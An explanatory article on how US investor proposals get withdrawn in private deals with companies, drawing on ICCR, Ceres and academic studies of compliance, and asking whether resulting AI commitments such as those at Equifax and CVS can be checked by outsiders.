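# Do privately negotiated withdrawals of investor proposals yield verifiable AI safety commitments?

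## How does an investor proposal come to be withdrawn?

A shareholder proposal is a request, a few hundred words long, that an investor wants all of a company's shareholders to vote on at the annual meeting. In the United States the vote is usually advisory, so the board doesn't have to act even if the proposal passes. American investors have filed proposals under federal rules since the 1940s, at first about matters such as executive pay and the choice of auditor. Around 1970 they also began filing them about pollution, discrimination and weapons, and some have recently filed them about artificial intelligence.

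Many proposals never reach the shareholder meeting. The proponent (the shareholder who files the proposal, or someone who files on the shareholder's behalf) talks privately with the company and then withdraws the proposal, often because the company has promised something in return. What do companies promise, do they keep their promises, and can outsiders tell whether they have? The record of such bargains is long for climate, political spending and workforce data, but short for AI.

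### From filing to ballot

The process depends on Rule 14a-8, a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. The rule requires listed companies to include qualifying proposals in the proxy statement, the document they send to shareholders before the annual meeting, and to put them on the ballot. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposed abolishing the rule.

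A proponent needs very little stock. The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, lets an investor file after holding $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one. Investors cannot pool their holdings to meet these thresholds. Before the amendments explained in the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020), holding $2,000 or 1 percent of the company's securities for one year was enough. The thresholds are still low enough that orders of nuns file proposals, as do city pension funds. Each filer may submit one proposal per meeting, of at most 500 words, and must keep the shares until the meeting.

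The company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. The proponent must also send specific times, between 10 and 30 days after filing, when he or she can meet company staff or speak to them by phone. The rule does not require the company to accept, but companies often call, and the negotiation usually starts there. This call is seldom the first contact between the two sides. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of faith-based and other investors whose members file hundreds of proposals a year, describes filing as a step its members take when earlier dialogue has stalled.

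A company that would rather fight can try to keep the proposal off the ballot. It may point to a procedural defect, or argue that the proposal concerns ordinary business, duplicates another one, or asks for something the company has already substantially done. It must give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement. Companies traditionally sent these reasons as a no-action request, which asks SEC staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The replies bind nobody, but in practice they largely settled which proposals went to a vote, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains. (Staff stopped ruling on most requests in November 2025.)

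An exchange at Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, illustrates the timeline. On September 10, 2024, Deere received a proposal about its charitable giving from the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group. Deere sent its no-action request on October 22, exactly 80 days before it planned to file its proxy statement. The staff of the SEC (2025) rejected all three of Deere's arguments on January 6, four days before the planned filing. During the eleven weeks between the request and the decision, neither side knew whether there would be a vote, which made it a good time to settle.

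A proposal ends when shareholders vote on it, the company excludes it, the proponent withdraws it in return for a promise, or the proponent withdraws it without a promise, which is called a unilateral withdrawal. Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), a law firm's survey for its clients, counts 802 proposals across the market in the 2025 season. Shareholders voted on 55 percent of them, companies excluded 25 percent, and proponents withdrew 13 percent. The survey does not separate withdrawals made in return for a promise from unilateral ones, and outsiders can find it very hard to tell them apart.

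### A withdrawal for nothing, or perhaps for something

In July 2024, for example, Deere announced that it was scaling back some of its diversity policies. As You Sow, a non-profit that represents shareholders, responded in September with a proposal on behalf of Amalgamated Bank. The non-profit asked Deere to report on whether its workplace was meritocratic, with figures on hiring, promotion and retention by gender, race and ethnicity.

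Deere asked the SEC staff for permission to leave As You Sow's proposal out of its proxy statement, arguing that it duplicated one from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. The staff disagreed, according to As You Sow's *SEC Rejects Deere’s Attempt to Block Shareholder Resolution Addressing Company’s Rollback* (2025). Governance Intelligence reported that both proposals went into the proxy statement for the meeting of February 26, 2025. As You Sow withdrew its proposal two days before the meeting, even though it had secured a vote.

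Deere said in a corporate filing that As You Sow "unilaterally withdrew" the proposal, and Bloomberg Law's *Deere Shareholder Withdraws Bid for Workforce Diversity Data* (2025) repeated the phrase. As You Sow's own account does not really contradict this. In a press statement that carries the wrong year, As You Sow (2024) mentioned several months of dialogue, then quoted Deere's earlier public statements about the value of a diverse workforce and wrote, "We hold them to their words." The group named no new report, figure or date.

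Yet As You Sow's online tracker entry for the case, *Deere & Co*, lists its status as "Resolution Withdrawn, Agreement Reached". Deere may have given a private assurance that its lawyers did not regard as a promise, or the tracker may use one label for every withdrawal that follows a conversation. An outsider cannot tell which. A researcher counting agreements would therefore include Deere if they used the tracker, but not if they used Deere's filing.

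As You Sow did not explain why it gave up a vote it had fought for. Its statement complained that large asset managers had stopped supporting proposals on social and environmental issues, so a reasonable guess is that it feared an embarrassing result. In a later and much clearer case at the same company, the public at least knows what the company conceded. In the 2026 season, the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) asked Deere to stop considering diversity when it selects directors. Deere made the change, and NLPC withdrew its proposal by agreement.

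### Why both sides deal

The direct cost of a proposal is small for a listed company. The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save roughly $49,000 per proposal, a figure McRitchie (2026) quotes in *Lobby Day* while arguing against abolition. The main benefit of a deal for the company is control. It avoids a public count of dissatisfied shareholders and gets a say in the wording of whatever it agrees to do. Sometimes a deal also prevents further proposals. In 2026, Axon Enterprise, which makes Tasers, settled a lawsuit over an excluded proposal by agreeing to disclose certain political spending over five years. According to Gibson Dunn, the proponent agreed in exchange not to file on political spending again during that time.

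A proponent who withdraws a proposal gives up an uncertain advisory vote in exchange for a specific act by the company. Withdrawing also avoids the risk of a low vote, which can keep a topic off the ballot for years. A company may refuse a proposal on the same subject if the most recent vote was within the past three years and support was below 5 percent when the subject had been voted on once, 15 percent when twice, or 25 percent when three or more times. The six AI proposals that went to a vote in the 2026 season averaged 7.9 percent support, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

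A board can ignore a vote on an investor proposal, but the vote still gives investors bargaining power because directors need shareholders' votes to keep their seats. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, public and union pension funds organised campaigns against directors at companies that had disregarded majority votes, and boards grew more responsive. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004, which found that the share companies implemented nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40 percent. Companies still left more than half unimplemented, so even a majority vote only puts pressure on a board.

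Smaller votes may also have some effect, though the evidence is weaker. ICCR's *2023 Proxy Season Recap* (2023) says a vote of 25 percent focuses management's attention, but ICCR is not a neutral source. The classic anecdote is Campaign GM, a set of proposals to General Motors in 1970. Two reached the ballot and won less than 3 percent of the vote. Within months the company had named its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social conduct. Nobody can say for sure whether it would have done so without the campaign.

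A negotiated withdrawal depends on the company believing that a vote will happen and that the result might hurt it. In 2026, only 29 proposals in the whole market won majorities, and nine in ten of those concerned governance, such as how shareholders elect directors. No environmental or AI proposal won a majority. A board facing a request about AI therefore has little reason to fear a vote and will probably offer less to avoid one.

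The prospect of a vote can still influence a company after it has excluded a proposal. BJ's Wholesale, a retail chain, told the SEC in the 2026 season that it would leave out Trillium Asset Management's proposal on greenhouse gas emissions, and SEC staff did not object. Trillium then told BJ's that it would use the company's bylaws to bring several proposals to the meeting and would pay for the campaign itself. Trillium says this led to a successful negotiation and that it never had to submit the extra proposals.

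### How many withdrawals win a promise?

ICCR publishes the most useful running count of withdrawals because it separates those made for an agreement from the rest. The figures below come from its 2023 recap, *2025 Proxy Season Recap* (2025) and *2026 Proxy Season Recap* (2026), and the rates are calculated from those figures.

| Season | Proposals | Withdrawn for an agreement | Rate | Withdrawn for other reasons | Kept off the ballot | Voted on | Result pending |
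|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 454 | 122 | 27% | 12 | 11 | 252 | 57 |
| 2025 | 347 | 66 | 19% | 34 | 85 | 148 | 14 |
| 2026 | 436 | 58 | 13% | 15 | 97 | 256 | 10 |

The rate halved in three years, partly because the number of agreements fell by more than half while companies kept far more proposals off the ballot. But the 2026 rate overstates the decline, because the mix of proposals also changed. Governance proposals jumped from 87 in 2025 to 255 in 2026, and a single ICCR member, Chevedden Corporate Governance, filed most of them. Almost all of them went to a vote or were excluded, and by ICCR's count only seven ended in an agreement.

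Take governance out and 51 of the remaining 181 proposals led to an agreement in 2026, or 28 percent. The same sum for 2025 gives 59 of 260, or 23 percent. In 2023 governance made up only 53 of the 454 filings, so the correction hardly matters. On social and environmental topics, then, roughly a quarter of the proposals that ICCR members file end in some kind of promise, and the rate shows no collapse. Investors simply filed far fewer such proposals. (Even this correction is rough, since Chevedden also obtained at least six of the 13 agreements on political spending and lobbying in 2026.)

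These numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. ICCR's stated test is that the company agrees to satisfy the proposal's main requests, but its examples include weaker agreements. Investors asked Aramark, a catering company, for a pay philosophy that would ensure a living wage. Aramark agreed to disclose more about what it pays hourly workers. ICCR fairly calls this "an important first step", but it is not what the investors had asked for.

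The recaps are also unclear in places. The 2026 edition counts seven governance agreements but names at least a dozen companies under that heading. Some of them may have changed their bylaws after talks, without a formal proposal. The edition also lists four companies with diversity agreements in exactly the same words as the 2025 edition. Either the companies renewed their promises or the text was copied from the previous year.

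Market-wide data are less complete. Gibson Dunn relies mainly on databases from Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, and warns that proposals may be missing if the proponent withdrew them without disclosing it publicly. Gibson Dunn counts 46 withdrawals across the entire market in 2026, but ICCR's members alone report 73, including 58 in exchange for agreements. For 2025, ICCR's members report 100, which would leave only six of the withdrawals in Gibson Dunn's count for all other proponents in the country combined.

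Differences in coverage may explain part of the mismatch. Gibson Dunn gives another reason for 2026, when some companies negotiated a withdrawal but never formally took back their request to exclude the proposal, so the case can look like an exclusion. Many deals probably leave no public trace. If an investor files a proposal in October and withdraws it in November, before the company publishes anything, outsiders may never learn of it. These counts also omit promises that investors win without filing a proposal, through private dialogue with the company, known as engagement.

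### Disclosure, safety and what an outsider can check

Two of ICCR's 2026 agreements concern AI. Equifax, which sells consumer credit data, agreed to disclose information about the risks and opportunities of its use of AI, including how it governs AI and how AI affects people. CVS Health, the pharmacy and insurance group, agreed to expand its disclosure on AI and to take further steps to ensure that its board has enough expertise in AI and cybersecurity.

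The Equifax promise is an AI disclosure commitment, which is a promise to publish information about how a company uses or governs AI. The main part of the CVS promise is also a disclosure commitment, while the part about the board concerns who supervises the technology. An AI safety commitment is a promise to limit harm from AI systems themselves, for example by testing a model for a particular danger before releasing it, keeping certain safeguards running, refusing certain uses, or allowing outside review. ICCR's summaries don't mention any promise of this kind from Equifax or CVS.

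Disclosure can lead to safety, because a company that has to describe its controls may discover that it has none, and investors can press harder once they know what is missing. But Equifax could keep its promise by publishing an accurate account of a system that treats people badly. A request that a company change its conduct can easily become a promise of information, as it did in the Aramark bargain. Counting "AI agreements" without separating promises to disclose from promises to change conduct will overstate how much safety investors have obtained.

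Here, a promise is verifiable if someone outside both the company and the negotiation can check from evidence whether the company kept it. Verifiability depends on the promise and its circumstances, not on whether the company keeps it. The outsider needs to know roughly what the company promised, the promise has to be specific enough that the company could break it, and there must be evidence besides the company's own assurance.

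Companies' commitments vary in how easily they can be checked. Toll Brothers, a home builder, agreed in 2026 to report specified categories of greenhouse gas emissions for three years, and anyone can check the reports for these figures. Lululemon, the clothing company, committed to "continuing its efforts" to measure more precisely how its fabrics shed plastic fibres. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that it had broken this commitment.

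Disclosure promises do better on this test because keeping one produces a public document, although the document doesn't prove that its contents are true. Safety promises are harder to verify because the testing, safeguards and refusals mostly happen inside the company. A firm could keep such a promise fully or ignore it entirely, and outsiders would see no difference.

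## What do withdrawal agreements say, and who can read them?

A withdrawal agreement can be anything from a few emails to a signed contract. The parties rarely publish it, so outsiders often can't find out exactly what the company promised. Sarah Haan's *Shareholder Proposal Settlements and the Private Ordering of Public Elections* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2016) provides a rare look at the documents themselves.

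Haan, then a law professor at the University of Idaho, studied promises to disclose political spending. American law seldom requires companies to report their own election spending, and many non-profits that spend on elections don't have to name the companies that fund them. Investors have therefore sought disclosure one company at a time.

### Collecting the documents

Between August and October 2015, Haan interviewed people who worked for investors, companies and outside organisations. Investors' representatives described detailed written agreements, and she set out to get copies. Most came from the Center for Political Accountability (CPA), a Washington non-profit that writes a template proposal on political spending and keeps a partial archive of the resulting agreements. She got others from investors and the internet. A request under New York's Freedom of Information Law produced some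 agreements made by public pension funds, but that law doesn't cover private funds.

The papers covered about 120 companies and went back to 2005. Haan kept only the agreements that recorded a specific promise of disclosure in exchange for a withdrawal. That left 42 agreements with 41 companies, from 2009 to 2015. The CPA had by then reported 141 agreements on political spending, so even with access to the main archive, Haan could document less than a third of that number.

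Some participants refused to share anything, even when she promised not to attribute the details to them. The 42 agreements are therefore not a representative sample, and it is hard to say in which direction they are biased. Most proposals on the subject followed the CPA's template, so these agreements may be more precise than those on subjects where investors have no standard text.

### What companies promise

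Only four of the 42 agreements were single documents with a signature line for each party. More often the company set out the deal in a letter or memorandum, and the investor replied with a letter withdrawing the proposal. Some parties handled the whole exchange by email.

The agreements were informal, but they were often long and technical, with definitions borrowed from election law and the tax code. A proposal is limited to 500 words, which is too few for that much detail. An investor who wants a company to follow a complicated rule therefore has a practical reason to negotiate, whatever the chances of winning a vote.

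Agreements typically set when the first report would appear on the company's website and how often the company would update it. Thirteen companies agreed to report twice a year and one quarterly. The other 28 agreements required reports at most once a year. The CPA's template asks for two reports a year, so most of these companies conceded less than the standard request. The difference matters because a report published after December 31 comes too late for people voting that November.

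The parties also bargained over which payments were large enough to report. Of the agreements, 29 set a threshold for payments to trade associations. The threshold was $50,000 or more in 20 of them, $25,000 in six and lower in three. The remaining agreements either set no threshold or didn't cover such payments. In a 2010 email exchange, a large company offered to name the trade associations to which it paid more than $100,000 a year, and a public pension fund negotiated the threshold down to $50,000.

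Dow Chemical's reports give some idea of how much spending a disclosure threshold can hide. In 2013 Dow named the 25 trade associations and similar groups to which it had paid at least $50,000. The next year it lowered the threshold to $25,000 and named 35. Haan calculates that the lower threshold revealed another $213,307 in payments, which she thinks citizens would find significant. That was less than 4 percent of the nearly $6 million Dow reported that year, though it could pay for a lot in a local election.

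Other terms concerned how companies made decisions. Some companies agreed to explain why they spent money on politics, or to identify the employees who could approve it. One promised to revise a board committee's charter so that the committee would oversee political activity. Another promised to amend its code of conduct to require senior managers' approval.

Some agreements didn't require the company to publish anything. The company would review its own spending and, in some cases, discuss the results privately with the investor. One company wrote in 2009 that it would welcome "periodic meetings with you throughout each year". Grist's *Apple just launched its first self-repair program* (2022) reported that Google had similarly agreed to meet investors twice over the following year about its plans for phone repairs. Such meetings may be useful to the investor, who can ask about things a published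 report doesn't cover, but they give everyone else almost no evidence, since an outsider can't even tell whether they took place.

The investor usually gave up only the proposal. Haan looked for signs that investors had also traded their votes on other matters and found none. But one agreement from 2009 restricted what the investor could say: it could announce the new policy, "citing the respectful and constructive dialog" behind it, provided the company could review the statement before publication. A press release about a withdrawal may therefore be partly the company's work, even when it carries only the investor's name.

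### What the public can find

A withdrawn proposal normally does not appear in the proxy statement or in the SEC's public database of company filings. One exception was a proposal to Deere, which the group As You Sow withdrew after shareholders had received the text. When Haan wrote, no public register listed withdrawn proposals, the companies that had settled them or the terms of the settlements.

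An agreement occasionally becomes public because the company first tried to exclude the proposal. If the two sides settle while a no-action request is pending, the company writes to the SEC to withdraw the request and sometimes attaches the agreement. One such attachment shows what Celgene, a drug company, promised the pension plan of a public employees' union in March 2015. Celgene agreed to disclose the money that went to lobbying through any American trade association to which it gave at least $50,000 a year. If a company never challenges the proposal, it has no request to withdraw, so no agreement becomes public this way.

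The parties can also publish the agreement themselves. Haan found only two political spending agreements that a party had put online, one between Valero Energy and New York State's pension fund and the other between Dow and As You Sow. As You Sow has also posted agreements on other subjects, including one with Carrizo Oil & Gas on fracking and one with Dunkin' Brands on the titanium dioxide in its powdered sugar.

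Even the full text of an agreement may omit some of what the parties agreed. Dow's 2014 agreement set no reporting threshold, yet Dow halved its threshold from $50,000 that year. Haan suspects that the change was an informal part of the deal. If she is right, someone reading the agreement could not have known that a later return to $50,000 would break a promise.

More often the public gets a press release or a line in an investor's annual summary. The investment firm Clean Yield reported "agreement reached" at Corning, Lincoln National and Southern Company in 2016 but gave no terms. Companies tend to present the result as their own idea. The tobacco company Altria called its political reports "voluntary disclosures" on its website, although it had agreed to them in a deal with the New York City Comptroller's office.

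In its 2013 proxy statement, Boeing named the investor that had filed a proposal on political spending and told readers where to find its policy. Cardinal Health, a medical distributor, disclosed less. In 2015 it said only that it would start publishing an annual report after "considering feedback received from shareholders", although it had made a deal with the Teamsters union. The union's own summary of the season didn't mention the proposal either.

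Journalists sometimes report the details of these agreements. Fortune's *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement government* (October 2021) described company correspondence that Bloomberg had seen. Microsoft had promised a review of how its products affected human rights when police, immigration and other agencies used them, and a group of investors that included an order of nuns had withdrawn its proposal. Microsoft confirmed the review and had pledged to publish the report the following year. Outsiders could therefore check whether the report appeared, partly because a reporter had seen private letters.

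Changes in corporate governance are easier to follow. A company that amends its bylaws has to file the amendment with the SEC within four business days, so shareholders can read the new rule even if they never hear about the deal behind it. Most social and environmental policies don't require an equivalent filing, and a promise about how a company tests or uses AI normally wouldn't either. Some companies post such policies on their websites, but usually only the current version, so a reader can't be sure that it matches what the company agreed to.

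### How Regulation FD affects the bargain

Securities law gives the parties one reason to think about confidentiality: Regulation FD (for "Fair Disclosure"), which has applied since October 2000. The SEC explained in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) that companies had been giving analysts and favoured investors early warning of news such as poor earnings, so those investors could trade before everyone else found out.

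Suppose an energy company is negotiating over a climate proposal, and its finance director tells an asset manager that the company will close two large power stations ten years early. Whether Regulation FD applies depends on several conditions.

The speaker has to be a senior official or someone who regularly deals with investors or market professionals, and the finance director qualifies. The listener has to be on the list in the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the current text of the regulation. The list covers brokers, investment advisers, large investment managers and funds, and any shareholder who might foreseeably trade on the news, so the asset manager qualifies too.

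Finally, the information has to be non-public and material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The early closure of two large power stations is probably material.

The company must also tell the public about the plan, at the same time if the finance director disclosed it intentionally, or promptly after realising what happened if the disclosure was accidental. It can file a Form 8-K, which American companies use to report important events, or use another method that reaches the public broadly.

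The company may share the plan with the asset manager without publishing it if the manager expressly agrees to keep it confidential. According to SEC staff answers reproduced in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100* (2009), the company doesn't need a separate promise not to trade, though insider trading law still applies. To tell an investor about a material promise lawfully, a company must therefore either announce it publicly or get the investor's express agreement to keep it confidential.

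All this applies only to material information, and most of the promises in Haan's collection were probably too minor to qualify. A yearly list of political donations, for example, is unlikely to affect the share price. Haan describes one agreement that required the parties to keep their communications confidential, and thinks Regulation FD was the likely reason. The rule can explain caution during the talks, but it doesn't explain well why the final promise would be kept private, because a company can always comply by publishing it.

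An AI safety promise could be different. If a company told an investor that it would delay an important model for further testing, the news might well affect the share price. If so, the company would have to announce the delay or get the investor to agree to keep it confidential.

### Why the parties prefer privacy

The participants who turned Haan down said they regarded an agreement between a shareholder and a company as a private document. There are probably other reasons for secrecy. A company that describes a promise in its proxy statement may be liable if the description is materially false or misleading. Managers may also prefer fighting a vote to settling publicly, and an investor who cares about the result may accept secrecy to get a deal. The best argument for privacy is that a modest private promise the company keeps is worth more than a public one it would never have made.

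Haan takes a much less charitable view, arguing that managers want to avoid an embarrassing vote and can often settle without asking the board. The fund that filed the proposal knows it would probably fail. If the fund settles, it can advertise a success to its clients and keep all the credit, whereas it would share any benefit from a better policy with every other shareholder. A small concession may therefore suit the fund better than a vote on a strong proposal. Haan found that companies commonly stopped complying later, but the fund keeps the credit even then.

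Secrecy removes the usual penalty for a bad bargain, because clients and other shareholders can't compare the press release with the agreement. They also can't easily seek better terms, because the company may be able to exclude their proposals on the ground that it has already substantially done what they ask.

The high thresholds and annual reports in the 42 agreements fit her account, but they don't prove it. Investors told her that the integrity of elections was not their main concern, and an annual report suits a fund that reviews its holdings once a year, so they may have got what they wanted. There is also no set of openly negotiated agreements to compare with these, and the pension fund that halved a threshold by email bargained hard in private. Her evidence does establish that a weak agreement could pass for a strong one, because almost nobody was in a position to notice.

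Haan suggests that the SEC could require companies to list in the proxy statement every qualifying proposal they received and its outcome, and could also require them to report each agreement on a Form 8-K. She accepts that companies and investors would then settle less often, but doubts that much would be lost, since some proposals would do better in a vote. This argument was more persuasive in 2016 than it is now, because six proposals on political spending or lobbying had won majorities in 2014, whereas no environmental or AI proposal did in 2026.

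### Microsoft's promise on repairs

An agreement Microsoft made in 2021 shows how much an outsider can learn when the investor is willing to talk. That June, As You Sow filed a proposal asking the company to analyse the environmental and social benefits of making its devices easier to repair, for example by providing parts, tools and instructions to the public (*Investors Urge Microsoft to Give Consumers Right to Repair Electronic Devices*, 2021).

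Before the filing, Microsoft had told As You Sow that it didn't think easier repairs would make its products more sustainable. Microsoft got in touch soon after the filing, and the two negotiated by video call and email for about three months. In October they signed an agreement, and As You Sow withdrew the proposal. Kelly McBee, who ran the campaign, told Morningstar that the agreement was not legally binding (*Don’t throw out your PC just yet*).

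As You Sow had asked for a report and got a promise of action as well, the reverse of what happened at Aramark. The public learned the terms mainly from As You Sow. The trade publication Resource Recycling (2021) attributed each promise to the group's description. The dates also come from McBee, through an earlier Grist article quoted in the forum thread *Microsoft’s Shareholders Demand Right-to-Repair*.

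| Microsoft's promise | Due | Public evidence by the end of April 2022 | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission an independent study of the effects of easier repair | Public summary by the start of May 2022 | Summary published on April 29 | Whether the summary appeared, when, and what it concluded |
| Supply certain parts and repair documents beyond its authorised repairers | End of 2022 | Independent repairers could buy Microsoft's service tools from iFixit, a repair company | Whether parts and documents were available, but not whether they were the intended ones |
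| Start new ways to make local repair easier | End of 2022 | A video on how to take one laptop apart | Whether Microsoft had done anything new, however small |

Microsoft kept the first promise on time. It hired Oakdene Hollins, a technical consultancy, and published a summary of the results, which found that repairing a device instead of replacing it could cut waste and greenhouse gas emissions by up to 92 percent. As You Sow announced this in *Microsoft Delivers on Promise to Investors* (2022). McBee said that Microsoft had told the group something different only a year before.

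The full study stayed private because of concerns about proprietary information, so anyone who wanted to test the 92 percent figure had to rely on what Microsoft chose to include in the summary. The agreement allowed this, but it left the public able to check the study's delivery more easily than its quality.

It is also unclear what the study covered. As You Sow's account of the promise mentioned both Surface computers and Xbox consoles, but Grist described a study of Surface devices only, and As You Sow's announcement referred to seven devices without mentioning the Xbox. The consoles may have belonged only to the part of the promise about finding new ways to offer repairs. The sentence in As You Sow's account can be read either way, and someone with only a summary of the terms can't tell which reading is right.

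The other two promises were closer to what the campaign wanted but harder to check. The phrase "certain parts" did not specify how many. The tools sold at iFixit were useful to repairers, but they were neither parts nor documents. As You Sow counted the laptop video as a new way to support local repair, which suggests that the promise required little.

In April 2022 Microsoft told Grist that customers would have more repair options by the end of the year, including "a limited pilot program" in which qualified independent shops could repair certain devices. In January 2023 an outsider could have asked those shops whether they had joined the pilot and what Microsoft had supplied, as long as someone had published their names.

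## How often do companies do what they agreed to do?

In the main studies of climate and political spending agreements, companies kept about three-quarters of their promises, and they kept a higher share of promises to change their governance. Few people have checked whether companies keep these agreements, and nobody has had a random sample because there is no full list of agreements. In the most recent large study, most of the people judging whether companies had kept their promises were investors who had filed the proposals and negotiated the agreements themselves.

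That study comes from Ceres, an American non-profit that organises investors on climate change. Ceres (2024) followed up promises companies made in the 2021 season. Ceres' *Shareholders Achieve Major Corporate Sustainability Improvements* (2015) reports the results of a similar exercise for 2014 and 2015. Haan compared the 42 agreements she had collected on political spending with what the companies later published.

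Two other groups of researchers studied corporate governance. In *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998) used the private letters of TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund for people who work in education. In *Towards the Declassification of S&P 500 Boards*, Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee (2013) reported on a campaign they ran from Harvard Law School on behalf of pension funds and other investors.

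| Study and period | Promises | Who judged | What counted as kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, 2021 | 66 on climate | Mainly the investors who filed | Fully or mostly implemented | 73% |
| Ceres, 2014 and 2015 | About 100, mostly on climate and forests | The investors | Fully met | 73% |
| Haan, 2009–2015 | 42 on political spending | Haan | The company still disclosed all it had promised | 76% |
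| Carleton and colleagues, 1992–1996 | Governance promises, from a group of 45 firms | The researchers | The firm took action to comply | At least 87% |
| Bebchuk and colleagues, 2012 | 48 on annual board elections | The investors' representatives | The company put the change to a shareholder vote | 37 of 48, with 11 due later |

### How Ceres got 73 percent

Ceres tracked 151 climate proposals in 2021. Investors withdrew 70 of them in return for a commitment, and in 2024 Ceres assessed the 66 commitments for which it had adequate information. *From Commitment to Implementation*, a summary by Ceres employees Berridge and Gerson, classifies 73 percent of these as "fully or mostly implemented", 23 percent as "partially implemented" and 3 percent as "not met".

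The reported counts for the two lower categories are 15 and two. Since 73 percent of 66 is about 48, the three categories add up to 65, one short of the total. Rounding doesn't explain the missing case, because 49 out of 66 would be 74 percent, and the summary doesn't account for it.

The four deals that Ceres didn't assess are a bigger gap. An investor who has lost touch with a company can't say much about what it did, so these deals may well have gone worse than the others. If all four failed, the rate falls to 48 out of 70, or 69 percent. If all four succeeded, and the stray case did too, it rises to 76 percent. The missing data therefore can't change the result much.

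The rate could change more depending on who judges whether companies kept their agreements. Ceres says that its analysis comes "primarily" from the shareholders who filed the proposals. They knew the terms and had often followed the company for years. But they had also claimed the deals as successes, so reporting a broken promise would mean admitting that they had made a bad deal. Ceres also has an interest in reporting success, because it helps investors negotiate and campaigns for more negotiation.

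Ceres recorded two failures. One was Bank of America, which had dropped a published restriction on financing fossil fuel projects in the Arctic. The other was Darden Restaurants, which had received a proposal asking it to report on its efforts to keep deforestation out of its supply chain. The filer told Ceres that talks were continuing, and Darden's website indicated that the company was working on the problem, so a more lenient assessor could have called this partial implementation.

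Investors also rated the quality of what companies had done, grading 84 percent of the implemented commitments "High" or "Medium". Ceres takes this as a sign of strong satisfaction. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same investors did the grading, and because it excludes commitments that companies did not implement and counts "Medium" as a good grade.

What a company had to do to implement a climate promise also matters. Berridge and Gerson argue that three years is long enough even for a company that promised to set a science-based emissions target. They say the company may need a year or more to gather data, and up to two more to set the target and have an outside body verify it. By that standard, the company has kept its promise once the target exists, whether or not its emissions have fallen.

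Companies that make these agreements do sometimes cut their emissions. After a proposal from New York State's pension fund in late 2020, the steel maker Cleveland-Cliffs agreed to set a goal of cutting its emissions by 25 percent by 2025, and it reached the goal early. It has since adopted a goal of "near net-zero" emissions by 2050, which nobody will be able to judge for decades.

Companies fell short on promises about plastics and packaging much more often than on promises about emissions goals and transition plans. Five of the 15 partly implemented promises concerned plastics and packaging. Ceres's whole data set, which also includes 18 proposals that won majority votes, had only 11 cases on that topic, so companies fell short on roughly half of their plastics promises. A similar estimate for emissions goals and transition plans is that companies fell short on only about three of about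 25 promises. This may be because a company can adopt an emissions goal at head office, but has to change its products to use less packaging.

### The earlier 73 percent

For the report on 2014 and 2015, 34 investors described what companies had promised them and scored the results from 1 to 5. Kourabas (2015) explains in *How Some Long-Term Investors are Fighting for Sustainability* that a 1 meant the company had done more than it promised and a 5 meant it had not kept its promise. Companies had fully met 73 percent of the commitments and at least mostly met 86 percent.

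Accounts differ on the number of commitments. Kourabas gives 91, while The Fifth Estate, an Australian news site, gives 101. The counts for each topic in Ceres's press release also add up to 101. Some deadlines had not yet arrived, so perhaps investors could score only 91 of the 101.

The share of promises that companies fully or mostly met fell from 86 percent in Ceres's earlier report to 73 percent in its 2024 results. Ceres says the 2024 results reaffirm the earlier ones, but the earlier report's headline figure, also 73 percent, counted only promises that companies had fully met.

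That doesn't prove companies became less reliable. The earlier report also covered promises that investors had won through dialogue without filing a proposal, and the promises it covered may have been easier to keep. Companies had also had less time to break them. Ceres published the report in October 2015, when promises from that year's season were only months old. Its examples of success included a goal that 3M had set, under pressure from Trillium Asset Management, to get a quarter of its electricity from renewable sources by 2025.

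The result was worse than the overall rate in the industry that mattered most. According to Kourabas, fossil fuel companies had fully met only six of the 15 commitments the report covered on the risks that climate policy posed to them.

ExxonMobil disappointed Kourabas most. In 2014 Arjuna Capital and As You Sow asked the company to explain how it tested its investments against a future in which global warming stays below 2 degrees. They withdrew the proposal when Exxon agreed to publish a report on the subject. In the report, Exxon wrote that governments were highly unlikely to restrict fossil fuels enough to meet that limit, and it didn't address what would happen to its reserves if they did. Anyone could verify that Exxon had published the report it promised, but the report didn't answer the investors' question.

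### What independent researchers found

Carleton and colleagues had access to TIAA-CREF's correspondence with 45 firms it contacted about governance between 1992 and 1996, which outsiders almost never get to see. TIAA-CREF reached an agreement with more than 95 percent of the firms, and in more than 70 percent of cases it did so without a shareholder vote. The researchers independently confirmed that at least 87 percent of the firms, or about 39, had acted to comply.

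This figure is stricter than Ceres's because "at least" makes it a minimum. Firms whose conduct the researchers couldn't confirm don't add to it, whereas Ceres excluded them from its calculation. But a company may take action to comply without complying fully. TIAA-CREF was also a very large and well-known investor, and companies might be more willing to break agreements with a small fund or a religious order.

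The Harvard campaign asked companies for one specific change, the election of all directors every year. Many American companies had classified boards, in which only some directors, typically a third, face election each year. Bebchuk and colleagues sent proposals to 89 large companies for their 2012 meetings, and 48 agreed to put the change to a shareholder vote. Of these, 37 did so that year and the other 11 were due to follow at later meetings. Bebchuk and colleagues reported no broken promises.

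*Toward Board Declassification in 100 S&P 500 and Fortune 500 Companies* (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2014) reports that by the end of 2013 the campaign had agreements with 100 companies, and 81 boards had moved to annual elections. Some of the 81 may have acted because they had lost a shareholder vote, not because of an agreement, and seven of the promised votes were still to come, so these figures don't show 81 percent compliance. The campaigners were reporting on their own success, as Ceres's investors were, but that hardly matters here because anyone can check a company's proxy statement for the promised vote.

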